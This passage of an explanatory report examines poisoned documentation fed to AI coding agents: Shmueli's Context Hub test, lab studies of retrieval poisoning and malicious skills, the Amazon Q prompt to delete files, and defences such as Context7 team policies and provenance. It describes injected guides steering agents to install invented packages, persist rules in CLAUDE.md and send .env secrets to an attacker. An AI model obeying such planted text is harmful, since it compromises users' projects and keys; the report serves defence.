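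A maintainer who read Shmueli's guides carefully might well have rejected them. An instruction to edit `CLAUDE.md` is unusual in a payment guide, and a quick search would have shown that the packages didn't exist. An attacker could avoid both problems by leaving out the instruction and registering the packages first. The guides would then be more likely to pass review, but without the instruction the attack would lose the persistence that made it so effective.

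The test may have understated the danger in another respect. The packages didn't exist, so an agent that checked for them would have had reason to be suspicious. A real attacker would have published a package under that name, perhaps with a convincing description and working code. A model that refused an unknown package might have accepted one it could find on PyPI.

Shmueli's test showed that agents would write the false package name into a project, but nobody installed anything. Shmueli inferred the rest from how Python's installer works. A developer who runs `pip install -r requirements.txt` installs every listed package, and a malicious one could then run its code, as in slopsquatting. That code could steal keys or source code. It could also add the attacker's server to `~/.chub/config.yaml`, which lists where `chub` gets its documents, and so poison future lookups for every library.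 Clearing `chub`'s cache wouldn't undo this change, because the list of sources isn't stored there. Attackers have used malicious installation code many times, so this part of the argument is sound even though Shmueli didn't demonstrate it.

Shmueli has a service that competes with Context Hub and discloses this in the report. This is a reason to be careful with the report's interpretations. For example, the claim that "no validation occurs at any stage" leaves out the maintainer who has to accept each document. The competing interest is less of a reason to doubt the counts, which come from a simple script and from files that others can inspect. No independent group appears to have repeated the experiment.

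### What zero in 80 does and does not exclude

Opus never wrote the false dependency into `requirements.txt` or the code in 80 runs, but it could still do so at a low rate. If the true rate were *p*, the chance of seeing no cases in 80 independent runs would be (1 − *p*)^80. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3.7%, so a rate above roughly 4% is unlikely.

Even if Opus wrote the dependency in 1% of runs, an experiment of this size would find no cases about 45% of the time. A 1% rate would be a good result for a single developer, but across 100,000 lookups of a popular guide it would mean about 1,000 poisoned projects.

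The limit of 4% also applies only to further runs under the same conditions. All 80 runs used the same two guides and nearly the same prompts, so they are weak evidence of how Opus would respond to a different text. An attacker could depart from Shmueli's wording, test many versions on the model and submit the best one. The result is still good evidence that these two guides, which worked on Haiku every time, rarely or never got Opus to write the package into a project's code.

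By the same calculation, Haiku probably writes the false dependency in more than 96% of runs with these guides and warns in fewer than 4%.

### After publication

Shmueli released the test's code on GitHub in late March 2026. InfoWorld treated the findings as a warning about any source of documentation that isn't authoritative, in a report whose opening appears in Beauceron Security's *Context Hub vulnerable to supply chain attacks, says tester*. The Register, as summarised by SC Media, quoted Shmueli as saying that the maintainers put the volume of documentation ahead of security review. Ng and the other maintainers don't appear to have replied publicly to the findings.

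The `chub` program has changed at least once since the test. DepScope's package record *@aisuite/chub* (2026) lists version 0.1.4 and a last update on 27 April 2026. It also lists no known vulnerabilities, which means only that nobody has registered one. There appears to be no public announcement of a content filter or of verified "official" labels, and no one has published a repeat of the test on the newer version.

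As with Context7, the version number may not show whether protections have changed, because the maintainers could introduce stricter review or scan documents during the build without changing the program on users' machines. LAP recommends scanning for executable instructions and references to unverified packages. Such a scan would have caught both of Shmueli's guides, because neither package existed. If an attacker had already registered the package, the scan would also have to check whether it belonged in that library's documentation.

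## Laboratory experiments on poisoned manuals and code examples

Shmueli's test did not include searching for a document. On a service that searches its documentation, an attack works only if the poisoned passage ranks above clean passages on the same subject and the model then acts on it, for instance by copying a bad example.

Three laboratory studies tested both steps. *Exploring the Security Threats of Knowledge Base Poisoning in Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) and *CodePoisonRAG* (Gadey, Marey and Dmitrienko, 2026) added insecure code examples to a collection of sound ones. *ImportSnare* (Ye, Su and Qian, 2025) altered code manuals so that models would import a package of the attacker's choice. The main experiments in all three used retrieval-augmented code generation, in which a program retrieves passages, puts them in a prompt with the user's question,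 and has a model write code in a single reply. The models could not run their code or look anything up.

### How a search by similarity chooses passages

An embedding model converts a passage into a list of numbers, 1,024 of them in Gadey's experiment. Passages about similar things get similar lists. The system converts each question in the same way and scores every passage by cosine similarity, which measures how closely the passage's list and the question's list point in the same direction. A score of 1 is a perfect match. The system returns the passages with the highest scores.

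Suppose a developer asks how to let users download a log file from a Java web server, and the collection has 10,000 passages. The scores here are invented:

| Passage | Similarity to the question |
|---|---|
| Clean: downloads a log file and checks the file name | 0.81 |
| Poisoned: the same function without the check | 0.80 |
| Clean: lists the available log files | 0.66 |
| Clean: changes how much the server logs | 0.52 |
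| The other 9,996 clean passages | Below 0.50 |

If the system returns three passages, the model reads the poisoned one alongside two clean ones, so a passage that is 0.01% of the collection makes up a third of what the model reads. If the system returns only one, it returns the clean function, which ranks slightly above the poisoned one, but a slightly different question could reverse the order. The 9,996 passages on other subjects do not affect either result.

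The score measures what a passage is about, not whether its code is safe, so removing one check from the code hardly changes the score.

The three studies differed in ways that affect how to read their results:

| | Lin and colleagues | Ye and colleagues | Gadey and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection | 12,053 repaired functions in C, C++, Java and Python | Public code datasets for Python, Rust and JavaScript | 12,053 repaired functions from the same source as Lin's |
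| Search method | Embeddings, or BM25, which matches words | Embeddings | Embeddings, then a reranking model |
| Passages given to the model | One or three | Ten | Three |
| Models | GPT-4o, Llama-3 8B, CodeLlama 13B, DeepSeek-Coder-V2 16B | GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-V3 and R1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Qwen 3.5 9B, Code Llama 13B, DeepSeek-Coder-V2 16B |
| Amount of poison | From one function (0.008%) to one for every clean function | 0.02% to 2.81% of the collection by default | 85 functions (0.7%), one per question |
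| What counted as success | The new code is vulnerable | The new code imports the false package | The search returns the poison and the new code has the chosen weakness |
| Defences tested | None | A language model that looks for suspicious content | Security advice in the prompt; reworded questions |

### How often the poisoned passage reached the model

Lin and colleagues first assumed that the attacker knew the question. For each question, they added the most similar vulnerable function they had. The embedding search returned vulnerable code for 38% of questions when the system retrieved a single passage. Adding nine vulnerable functions instead of one raised this only to 42%.

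The contest was so close because of how the dataset is built. It pairs each vulnerable function with its repaired version, and the collection already contained the repaired version. In most cases, the poisoned passage was therefore probably competing with a nearly identical clean one, as in the log file example.

BM25 returned vulnerable code for only 5% of questions, but it ranked the right function first for just 14%, compared with 79% for embeddings. A service could hardly use it as a defence, because it would lose most of the correct passages too.

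Poisoning was much harder when the attacker didn't know the questions and had to spread vulnerable functions across common programming tasks. After about 2,400 were added, they made up only 9% of what the embedding search returned, and it took 9,642 to reach 35%.

Questions about a library are probably easier to predict than those in this blind test, since many users of a web framework will ask how to install it or add a login page. In a test closer to this situation, Ye and colleagues prepared the poisoned manuals using 80% of a set of real programming questions and tested them on the other 20%. On average, roughly four to nine of the ten passages returned for Python and Rust questions were poisoned, and about two or three for JavaScript.

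These figures are so high partly because Ye and colleagues poisoned every relevant manual that the practice questions had retrieved. In a separate test with matplotlib, a Python plotting library, the attack began to work better once they had poisoned about 3% of the documents that mentioned the library, or 0.01% of the whole collection.

Gadey and colleagues got all 85 poisoned functions into the top three results for the matching questions, even after reranking. A reranking model processes the question together with each candidate passage, so it can estimate relevance more precisely than a search that compares separate numerical representations of the two. This gave no protection because the poisoned functions were relevant to the questions.

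Poisoned functions were also easier to get retrieved in this test than in Lin's. The search could return three functions, so a poisoned one could be included without outranking its clean original, and each question described what the poisoned function did. Rewording the questions did not affect retrieval. The search returned a poisoned function only eight times on 50 coding tasks that the poison was not designed for.

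### Copying an insecure example

Gadey's experiment included the log file case, in which the altered function omits the original's check that the requested file is inside the log folder. If a developer uses the altered function, a visitor to the website could request a file elsewhere on the server, perhaps one that contains passwords.

Unlike a malicious package, an insecure example does nothing on the developer's machine, and the attacker gains nothing until someone publishes the software and the attacker finds it. But the weakness may then expose everyone who uses that software, and it can stay in the software long after the service removes the example.

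With the embedding search and one retrieved passage, Lin and colleagues measured these shares of vulnerable code:

| Model | Clean collection | One poisoned function | Nine poisoned functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26% | 42% | 47% |
| Llama-3 8B | 18% | 34% | 37% |
| CodeLlama 13B | 29% | 48% | 53% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 16B | 25% | 44% | 50% |

CodeLlama wrote vulnerable code for 29% of questions even with a clean collection, so the poison added 19 percentage points to reach the 48% highlighted in the paper's abstract. The search returned vulnerable code for only 38% of questions. Assuming the other questions were unaffected, the increase on those 38% was about 50 points, so CodeLlama was evidently quite likely to copy a weakness it had read.

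Lin and colleagues used a language model to decide which code was vulnerable. They checked a sample by hand and found that the model was right in 72% to 84% of cases, depending on the programming language. The model also made mistakes on code from the clean collection, so the increases in the rate of vulnerable code are better evidence than the individual rates.

The poison had almost no effect on how closely the new code resembled a correct solution, so a developer who checked only whether the program worked would probably not have noticed anything wrong.

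Gadey and colleagues found higher rates, with the chosen weakness appearing in 93% of Code Llama's answers and 80% of those from each of the other two models. When they replaced the poisoned functions with clean ones, Code Llama still produced the weakness in 25 of 85 answers, or 29%.

The poisoned functions also contained comments falsely claiming that the code was safe. These made very little difference. Code Llama reproduced the weakness in 79 of 85 answers with the comments and 77 without them. This is the clearest evidence in the three studies that a poisoned example can work without instructions or persuasion.

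The exact rates are less certain. The main judge found the weakness in 80% of Qwen's answers, but when Gadey and colleagues had a second language model judge them, it found the weakness in all of them. All three models tested are also small. A stronger model might notice the missing check, but they didn't test one.

#### Security advice in the prompt

CodeGuarder, the defence in Gadey's experiment, finds advice about relevant security weaknesses and adds it to the prompt. The model then has both the poisoned example and a warning about that kind of mistake.

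| Model | Weakness present without CodeGuarder | Weakness present with CodeGuarder |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 80% | 40% |
| Code Llama 13B | 93% | 71% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 16B | 80% | 60% |

The advice halved the rate for Qwen, but the other two models often followed the example instead. The advice kept almost none of the poison out of the prompt, since 84 of the 85 functions still reached Code Llama. Lin and colleagues suggest choosing at random among several good matches instead of always taking the best one, but did not test this.

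### Steering a model towards a chosen package

The manuals in Ye and colleagues' study did contain persuasion. They recommended the false package in code comments, and they included extra text to raise their position in the search results. The table gives the share of test questions for which the model imported the false package:

| Real package → false package | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
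|---|---|---|---|---|
| `matplotlib` → `matplotlib_safe` (Python) | 68% | 10% | 27% | 26% |
| `pandas` → `pandas_v2` (Python) | 36% | 38% | 16% | 23% |
| `requests` → `requstss` (Python) | 13% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| `regex` → `regex_safe` (Rust) | 50% | 50% | 33% | 50% |
| `scraper` → `rsscraper` (Rust) | 63% | 67% | 65% | 96% |
| `uuid` → `uuid_safe` (JavaScript) | 10% | 1% | 10% | 5% |

The abstract reports success rates above 50% for popular libraries such as matplotlib and seaborn, but these are the highest rates. For matplotlib, only GPT-4o mini exceeded 50%, while the other five commercial models ranged from 3% to 27%. The seaborn rates are all multiples of one fifteenth, which suggests there were only 15 test questions and the highest rate, 53%, represents eight answers.

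Models mostly corrected the misspelling `requstss` but often accepted names that sounded like a safer or newer version of a package. Depending on the model, between 20% and 53% of answers even imported a package called `malware_seaborn`.

A plain recommendation sometimes worked too. GPT-4o mini imported `matplotlib_safe` for 19% of questions when the attack left out the text that raised a manual's ranking and used a single ordinary comment recommending the false package. For the scientific library scipy, the plain version succeeded slightly more often than the full method, 29% against 24%.

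The full method's success rate usually fell when the search system used a different embedding model from the one Ye and colleagues had tuned their text to. With GPT-4o mini, the rate dropped from 36% to between 1% and 30% for pandas, and from 45% to between 0% and 13% for scikit-learn, a machine-learning library.

As a defence, they asked DeepSeek-V3 to look for harmful code or suspicious packages in the retrieved passages, the full prompt or the model's answer. It caught some attacks in all three. Checking only the answer was cheapest but less accurate, and checking every retrieved passage would be expensive for a busy service.

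### From one large collection to a live service

The laboratory experiments put poisoned and clean passages in one collection, whereas Context7 usually searches only the entry the agent has chosen. An attacker would therefore usually have to poison that entry or get the agent to choose a poisoned one.

An attacker who owns a copy of a library's entry can remove the clean version of a passage, so the poisoned version has no similar passage to compete with. The hard part is getting the agent to choose the copy despite Context7's reputation rating. A false example in the official repository avoids that problem, but it has to compete with the publisher's other passages, much as in the experiments. Context7's search across several libraries in a single request is the closest match to the laboratory set-up.

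Ye's tuned text would probably work less well on Context7, because the attacker doesn't know which embedding model it uses. Ye and colleagues also expect reranking to weaken the method, though they didn't test this. An attacker could partly compensate by searching the service and seeing which passages it returns. The insecure functions in Gadey's study needed no tuning, and they stayed in the results after reranking.

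Screening is also likely to work better against some of these attacks than others. Ye and colleagues raised the ranking of their manuals with text that was mostly gibberish. A classifier might learn to flag such text, although they argue that code manuals often contain meaningless strings anyway. A function that lacks a check contains neither the prompt injection nor the malware patterns that Context7 screens for. A service would need to review the security of its code examples to catch it, and Upstash describes no such review.

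Context Hub delivers whole documents, so once an agent has chosen a guide, it receives any false example in that guide without a further search.

### Agents that can run code and install packages

Unlike the models in these three studies, a coding agent can test the code it writes. Ordinary tests would probably not reveal an insecure example, because the code does what the user asked. The log file function would pass a test that downloads a log file and fail one that requests a file outside the folder, but someone would have to think of writing the second test.

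An agent can also cause harm sooner, by running a bad example itself. Qu, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Supply-Chain Poisoning Attacks Against LLM Coding Agent Skill Ecosystems*, tested this with 1,070 poisoned skills. They hid malicious code, such as code that steals passwords, in the skills' examples and configuration templates, and asked each agent to process a file using the skill. The agents already had the skill, so the study didn't test retrieval.

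Across eight combinations of agent and model, between 11.6% and 33.5% of the skills led the agent to write or run the malicious code. The share of cases in which the agent ran it ranged from 2.3% for Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 to 27.1% for OpenHands with GLM-4.7. Inside Claude Code, GLM-4.7 ran the code in only 2.4% of cases, so the agent software made a large difference.

Some of these rates are too low. With OpenAI's Codex, 61% of the runs ended in technical errors, which Qu and colleagues counted as failed attacks. Codex wrote or ran the malicious code in about 30% of the runs that finished, compared with 11.6% of all runs.

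Qu and colleagues also gave Claude Code plain instructions to carry out the harmful actions. With Sonnet 4.6, it followed none of them but ran 25 of the 1,070 hidden examples, so leaving out the instruction helped the attack slightly against this agent. Automated analysis of their code caught 90.7% of the skills, and 2.5% got past both that analysis and the models' own safeguards. A documentation service could scan its examples in the same way. The scan would probably detect code that steals passwords more easily than code with a missing check, because sending passwords to a stranger requires suspicious code.

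An agent's main advantage against false packages is that it can look up a package's name before installing anything. In *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised*, Bagmar and Saraf (2026) tested whether agents do this. They altered the setup files of small projects, including the README, and asked agents to install whatever the project needed. The study covered seven models in four agent programs, including Claude Code and Codex.

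The agents caught obvious misspellings in nearly every run, which fits Ye's result for `requstss`. They were less reliable with plausible alternatives, such as `azurecore` for `azure-core`. Almost all of them missed changes to where a package came from, such as an instruction to download it from an unfamiliar server. One of Qu's examples, a nine-line script, similarly added the attacker's server to the places where Python's installer looks for packages. It was the only one of the 1,070 examples that all three models ran inside Claude Code.

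Bagmar and Saraf also kept the model the same and changed only the agent program. Detection of a package server on the local machine fell from 10 of 10 runs to 9 of 30, while detection of a remote server rose from 0 of 10 to 10 of 10. A team therefore can't infer how its agent will behave from tests of the same model in another program.

The agents in this study read setup files inside the project, which they may trust more than text from an outside service. Still, the results suggest Ye's attack would often work on an agent that could look up packages, if the attacker had registered a plausible name.

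## Services that take documentation only from the publisher

Closing a documentation service to public submissions stops strangers from submitting poisoned copies of popular libraries' documentation. Instead, a vendor can run a server for its own documentation, a tool can read whichever repository the user names, a compiler can convert official specifications, or a publisher can ship documentation inside the package. None of these guarantees that the publisher's staff wrote the text, because many publishers accept changes from outsiders. An attacker whose change is accepted reaches agents through the official source.

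### Microsoft Learn

Microsoft launched its Learn MCP Server in June 2025. Microsoft (2026) describes three tools: one searches the company's documentation site, one returns a whole article, and one searches for code samples. The server is free and requires no login. Microsoft says the index updates as pages change and refreshes completely once a day.

*Microsoft Learn*, a directory copy of the server's README, describes the server as "100% Trusted & Safe" because it reads only official Microsoft documentation. This restriction is a good reason to prefer the server to a web search, which might return a malicious site. But outsiders help write the official documentation. Microsoft invites anyone with a GitHub account to propose edits to documentation in its public repositories. Microsoft says the invitation doesn't cover training modules, which the server leaves out anyway.

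Microsoft's guide to pull requests describes how a proposed change gets published:

1. Automated checks look for merge conflicts and validation errors.
2. If the checks succeed, the system puts the changed article on a staging site, where people can preview it.
3. The contributor signs off by posting a set comment. Microsoft's own authors get an email when someone proposes a change to their articles.
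4. A reviewer merges the change, and it goes live in the next publishing run, typically at least once every weekday.

The guide describes no check for malicious instructions, so the reviewer is the main protection. It isn't clear that a person always does the review. An older copy of Microsoft's contribution basics says a person reviews every pull request in a public repository. The newer guide says a reviewer must merge a change before publication, but it also allows automatic merging when a change passes validation and meets "certain criteria", which the guide doesn't list. Automatic merging may apply only to staff or to trivial edits.

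Context Hub also relies on pull requests and reviewers. Microsoft's reviewers work for the company whose products the pages describe, so they are better able to notice a package that doesn't belong.

The server can't restrict a search to one version of a product. It has no filters, according to Microsoft's FAQ, although an agent can mention a scope in its query. An agent working on an old .NET project could therefore ask about the right version and still receive a passage about a newer one. The server also covers only Microsoft's products, so most projects need other sources.

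### Amazon Web Services

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, takes fewer changes from outsiders. InfoQ's *AWS Shifts Strategy* (2023) reports that AWS decided in 2023 to retire most of its public documentation repositories, partly because staff had to sync them with internal copies by hand. In October 2025, AWS still invited changes to its guide for EKS, a service for running applications in containers, and kept a public repository of code examples that it uses in its documentation.

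AWS lists blog posts, product announcements and Builder Center, its community site for developers, among the sources for the AWS Knowledge MCP Server, along with its manuals. A blog post may be correct when published but never updated. If the server also includes articles by Builder Center members, outsiders could add text to its sources without changing the manuals. AWS has a separate server for its documentation, which users run on their own machines.

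AWS promises that its Knowledge server provides the latest documentation, but doesn't mention matching it to an installed version. The latest documentation suits cloud services, which AWS updates centrally for its customers, but suits AWS's programming libraries less well because a project keeps the version it installed.

A third server lets agents change cloud resources as well as read documentation. Its preview gave them access to more than 15,000 AWS APIs (AWS, 2025), and AWS made the server generally available on 6 May 2026 (AWS, 2026). Customers can log the API calls and limit them through AWS's permission system. But an agent that reads a false instruction can change live resources through the same connection, even if its user has blocked the command line.

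### GitMCP

GitMCP is an MCP server that can read any public GitHub repository. According to GitMCP's README, it looks first for an llms.txt file, then falls back on the repository's README or other pages. Publishers don't have to set anything up, so GitMCP covers far more libraries than the vendors' servers do.

The "publisher" is whoever owns the repository that the user or the model names. GitMCP users can connect to an address for a single repository, so they choose the source once. GitMCP also has a general address, where the model supplies the owner and repository name with each request. Models invent package names, and they could presumably name the wrong GitHub account too. Context7 shows the model several candidates with a reputation rating for each, but a model that supplies a repository name itself may never compare it with alternatives.

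GitMCP relies on the repository's maintainers to vet the text. It looks for llms.txt first, and because people rarely open that file, a mistake there might go unnoticed for months, even if the same mistake in a README might draw a complaint within days.

The general tools take an owner and a repository but no version, so a project on an old release will probably get documentation for the current release. The tools also provide little documentation for a library whose README only links to a manual elsewhere. Claude Marketplaces' *GitMCP*, a directory listing, dates the last update to 15 December 2025, so GitMCP may no longer be under active development.

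### LAP

LAP, Shmueli's alternative to Context Hub, covers web APIs, not libraries. A program calls a web API over the internet, for example to take a payment through Stripe. The provider often publishes a specification, a machine-readable list of the addresses a program can call, the parameters each one takes and what it returns. LAP compiles the specification into a shorter format using fixed rules, without a language model. By July 2026, its registry held more than 1,500 specifications, according to LAP's *Lean API Platform*.

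In its lean mode, the compiler also removes free-text descriptions, along with any instruction hidden in them. Agents seem to lose little from this. LAP's *Deep Technical Context* reports 500 runs on 50 APIs with Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored mainly on whether the model chose the right address and parameters:

| What the model received | Average score (maximum 1) |
|---|---|
| No documentation | 0.40 |
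| The original specification | 0.825 |
| LAP's format with descriptions | 0.845 |
| LAP's lean format | 0.851 |

The differences between the three kinds of documentation were not statistically significant. These are the developer's own results, but they suggest that a service could drop most of the prose in an API specification without making agents noticeably worse at this task.

Some descriptions contain information that an agent needs. In an example on LAP's website, the description in Stripe's specification makes clear that an amount of 100 means 100 cents, or $1.00, but the compiled version lists the amount only as an integer. An agent without this information could charge a customer $1 for a $100 order. Models have learned a lot about Stripe, but they may not have learned the conventions of a smaller company. LAP's skills can restore such hints and add step-by-step instructions, and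 a language model can optionally rewrite them. A user who installs a skill therefore gets some free text again.

Even with the prose removed, the remaining fields can be false. A compiled file gives the base address for every call to the API. If an attacker changed that address, the program could send the user's API key to the attacker's server, and the file would contain no suspicious sentence for a classifier to find. LAP's `validate` command compares the compiled file with the specification, so it would catch an error by the compiler but not a false address that was already in the specification.

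When Shmueli published the Context Hub test, LAP claimed to have "no community-contributed content in the pipeline". But LAP invites people in its documentation to submit new compilations. To publish one, a user must log in with GitHub and type in a provider name. LAP now also invites API providers to register as verified publishers, but it doesn't explain what the verification involves or whether unverified users can still publish. About 3% of the entries carry a label showing that someone has reviewed them for general correctness. LAP compiled the rest automatically and warns that they may contain gaps.

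Users can request a particular version from the registry and compare their copy with the current one. The comparison tool gives changed descriptions its lowest severity rating, because a new description can't break a program. A malicious instruction added to a description would look like a minor edit. The safest way to use LAP is probably to download the specification from the provider's site and compile it locally, which avoids the registry.

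### Documentation inside the Next.js package

Next.js has the most exact way of matching documentation to the installed version. From version 16.2, the package includes the documentation for that release, so upgrading the package also updates the documentation. The agent reads the files from the project's folder without using the network. Projects on version 16.1 or earlier need a separate command to download a matching copy, according to Next.js's guide for coding agents, updated on 15 October 2026.

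The bundled text comes from the public Next.js repository. A build step copies the repository's `docs` folder into the package, as described in Next.js' *[AI] Ship bundled docs in next and generate AGENTS.md in create-next-app*. Vercel's staff and any outsiders whose changes they merge therefore write the text, and the project's maintainers review it.

Agents also have to know that the files exist. Since version 16.3, when the Next.js development server detects a coding agent, it adds a block of text to the project's `AGENTS.md` telling the agent to read the relevant bundled guide before writing any code. If a developer deletes the block, Next.js writes it again unless the project has set `agentRules: false`, the opt-out given in Next.js's announcement.

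Shmueli's poisoned guides used the same kind of file to make a false rule persist. The Next.js block is harmless and includes the location of the code that writes it. But developers who get used to tools editing their agents' instructions may be less likely to question an edit from another source.

The bundle doesn't contain the pages that explain individual error messages, which agents must fetch from the website. It also covers only one library.

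### When the official source is poisoned

An attacker who can't submit an entry to a service can try to change the documentation the service reads. They might get a pull request merged, steal a maintainer's account, take over the documentation website, or compromise the system that builds the package. The agent then receives the malicious text from the right publisher, so reputation scores and lists of approved sources don't reveal the attack.

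In July 2025, an attacker got a malicious prompt into the public repository of Amazon Q's extension for Visual Studio Code, a popular code editor, and Amazon shipped it in an official release. The prompt told the coding assistant to delete the user's files and cloud resources. Amazon reported that a syntax error had stopped the prompt from running. The prompt was in the extension's code rather than its documentation, but it still reached users' machines through the vendor's own release.

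A later attack on TanStack, which publishes JavaScript libraries, went through the build system. SLSA (2026), the project behind a security standard for software builds, explains that the attacker poisoned a cache shared by separate builds. An official build then used the cache and exposed the identity that signs TanStack's packages. This attack also targeted code, but Next.js copies its documentation into the package during the build, so a similar attack there could alter the bundled text without changing the repository.

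A pull request that changes only documentation is a more distinctive risk than a compromised release, because someone who controls a whole release can put malicious code in it anyway. Maintainers normally read program code with security in mind, but they may check a tutorial only for spelling and accuracy. An attacker might therefore be able to add a malicious package to an installation command, even if they could never get a malicious function past the maintainers.

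Context7 would import the same change the next time it refreshed its entry for the official repository, even if the entry was claimed and verified. Its classifier probably would not catch a plausible package name, but it might catch an overt instruction that the maintainers had missed, which is an advantage over reading the repository directly.

Once the maintainers find and correct the false passage, the time before agents stop receiving it varies widely:

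| What the agent reads | When the correction reaches the agent |
|---|---|
| Microsoft's server | After the next publishing run and index update, usually within a day or two |
| GitMCP | At the next request, apart from any delay from caching |
| Context7's copy of a repository | At the next refresh, which an agent's request triggers once the copy is 1 to 45 days old, or sooner if someone starts one by hand |
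| A LAP specification | After someone publishes a corrected version and the user downloads it |
| Documentation inside the Next.js package | After Next.js publishes a new release and the project upgrades to it |

Corrections and poisoned text both reach projects slowly through bundled documentation. A project that installed its copy before the attack keeps the clean text until it upgrades, while GitMCP would deliver the false version almost immediately.

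### Machine-written summaries such as DeepWiki

Cognition's DeepWiki uses language models to write an encyclopedia-style guide to a GitHub repository. Agents can read the guide or ask questions about the repository through an MCP server. This is most useful for libraries with little documentation of their own. Even when the guide is based on the official repository, a model writes the text, and the library's authors may not have approved it. The same is true of the explanations and researched answers that Context7 generates.

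Here too, the model can make mistakes or repeat a misleading comment from the source code. A reader who doubts a passage from GitMCP can search the repository for the same words, but checking a summary requires working out whether the code supports it, which takes more skill and time. Rewriting can help by accident, because the model may leave out an instruction hidden in the original text.

### Proof of origin and evidence of safety

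The package registries npm and PyPI now support provenance, a signed record that links a package to the place where its publisher built it. The record is strong evidence of where the package came from, and it covers any documentation shipped inside. It can expose a copy published by a stranger, and it lets a careful user trace the package to its source and inspect it.

npm's *Generating provenance statements* warns that provenance "does not guarantee the package has no malicious code". The TanStack attack showed that someone who can sign packages as the real project can publish a malicious one with a genuine provenance record that names the official repository. npm's provenance meets the second level of the SLSA standard, which requires a hosted build system and an authenticated record. The third level also requires builds to be isolated from one another, which SLSA concludes would have stopped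 the poisoned cache used in the attack.

The record also applies only to the file it describes. PyPI verified on 30 July 2026 that version 0.7.1 of LAP's compiler came from LAP's own GitHub workflow. That verification does not establish who submitted the Stripe specification in LAP's registry or whether the specification's base address is right.

Official documentation can be wrong even when nobody has attacked it. The blog post *Microsoft Launches New Way to Consume Documentation* describes an official Microsoft page with PowerShell commands that were correct in 2021 but had since become outdated. Microsoft had split the software into two modules and renamed the commands that relied on a test version of its service, but it hadn't updated the page. An agent using Microsoft's server could have received the outdated commands from an authentic and recently refreshed source.

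Evidence that a passage is correct or safe has to come from checking its contents. An agent can look for a function in the installed library, run an example in an isolated environment, or check who published a package before installing it. Running the outdated PowerShell commands would probably have produced an error immediately. But a malicious package can install and work normally while it steals the user's keys, so a successful run is much weaker evidence of safety.

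## What a team can restrict on its own side

A team can't check every passage of outside documentation before its agents read it, but it can limit which sources they use and what they can do with the text. Suppose a developer asks an agent to add a login page to a web application. The framework's genuine manual tells users to install `example-auth`. An attacker has written a setup guide with three false steps:

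1. Install `example-auth-core`, a package the attacker has published on npm.
2. Read the project's `.env` file and pass the login settings in it to the package's setup command, which sends them to the attacker.
3. Add a line to `AGENTS.md`, the project's instructions for agents, requiring the new package for all login code.

The attacker might put this guide in their own copy of the framework's repository and submit that copy to Context7, or get the guide merged into the official repository.

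### Context7's team policies

Owners and administrators of a Context7 teamspace can limit which entries its members' agents search. According to Context7's *Manage Policies*, they can turn off entire source types, such as websites or llms.txt files. For public libraries, they can either set minimum standards, with lists of exceptions, or allow only the libraries on a list they have picked. The settings have different effects on the two versions of the guide:

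| Setting | Guide in the attacker's copy | Guide in the official repository |
|---|---|---|
| No public repositories | Blocked | Blocked, unless the framework's website carries the same text |
| Reputation score of at least 7 | Blocked if the attacker's account is new, but not if it is an established account they bought or stole | Allowed if the publisher scores well |
| At least 10,000 GitHub stars | Probably blocked | Allowed if the framework is that popular |
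| Verified libraries only | Allowed if the copy has earned the badge | Allowed if the framework is verified |
| Hand-picked list | Blocked | Allowed if the framework is on the list |

The hand-picked list is the strongest setting against copies. Its entries can also cover a whole account, such as `/vercel`, or a domain, such as `stripe.com`, according to Context7's *Update teamspace policies*. Listing an account saves work but presumably admits every repository the account publishes later.

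Context7 enforces the policies on its servers, so an agent misled by a poisoned guide can't bypass them. But owners and administrators can change the policies through the API with a key that has write access. An agent that holds such a key could follow an instruction to add the attacker's library to the list of allowed libraries, so coding agents should have keys without write access.

The policies apply only to requests that carry one of the team's keys. Context7's API also accepts requests without a key, so a developer who omits the key would presumably search the whole public index. *Manage Policies* doesn't mention redirects, so an allowed entry might still redirect to one outside the list.

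Context7's *Pricing & Plans* lists access control in the free plan, so the main drawback of a strict list is delay. A developer who needs a missing library can send a request, which an owner or administrator approves or rejects. Until someone approves it, the agent has to work without that entry. The approver accepts a library rather than a particular text, and the publisher can change the text the next day.

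### Naming the library and version

A developer can tell the agent which entry to read, for instance `/vercel/next.js`, so that it can skip the search in which it might have chosen the copy. This takes almost no effort, but it is only an instruction. An agent that finds nothing useful in the named entry might still search and choose the copy, unless a policy blocks it.

The identifier can also include a version. Without one, Context7 returns the latest release it has indexed, according to its guide *Versioned Library Documentation for AI Coding Tools*. For a project with Next.js 15.1.2 installed, the guide recommends `/vercel/next.js@15`. This fixes only the major version, so a full version number is more precise if Context7 has indexed it. The Context7 instructions in GitHub's Awesome Copilot collection recommend a specific version when builds must be reproducible.

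Even a full version number in a Context7 identifier gives a weaker guarantee than a package lock file. npm's lock file normally records a hash, a short value calculated from the package's contents, and npm rejects a download that doesn't match. A Context7 identifier contains no hash, so the stored text can change while the identifier stays the same. Context7 lets library owners define a version by a branch, whose files can change at any time. A tag is more stable, but people with write access to the repository can usually move it. Context7's models may also write different explanations if it processes the same files again.

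The owner's rules may change too. Context7's API returns them separately from the snippets, and the documented format doesn't tie them to a version. A request for an old release therefore probably returns the current rules, though the documentation doesn't confirm this.

Choosing a specific version of the documentation protects the team if the attacker changed the official manual after that release. If the maintainers made the release while the false guide was in the repository, the team could still receive the guide even after the main branch is corrected, because the correction doesn't change the tagged files. When a library moves to a new major version, Context7 keeps the last release of the previous one, so the false guide could remain available in that release. Context7 doesn't keep that earlier release for libraries it has flagged for prompt injection.

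Team policies apparently can't enforce a version, since their lists contain only libraries, accounts and domains. A team can at least keep a record of what its agents received. The US National Security Agency's guidance, *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), recommends logging every tool call and, where feasible, a hash of its result. A hash can show that two results differ, but a team would need to save the text to find out which agents read the false guide.

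### Running Context7 in-house

Companies on Context7's enterprise plan can run the service on their own machines, but they have to maintain the server and supply the models that process the documentation. Upstash sets the price for each customer. The licence determines whether self-hosting keeps the guide out.

According to Context7, a company's server with an online licence still searches Context7's public index and fetches public libraries from it. Running this server helps keep the company's own documentation private, but the poisoned guide can still arrive unless a policy blocks it. With an offline licence, the server makes no requests to Context7's cloud.

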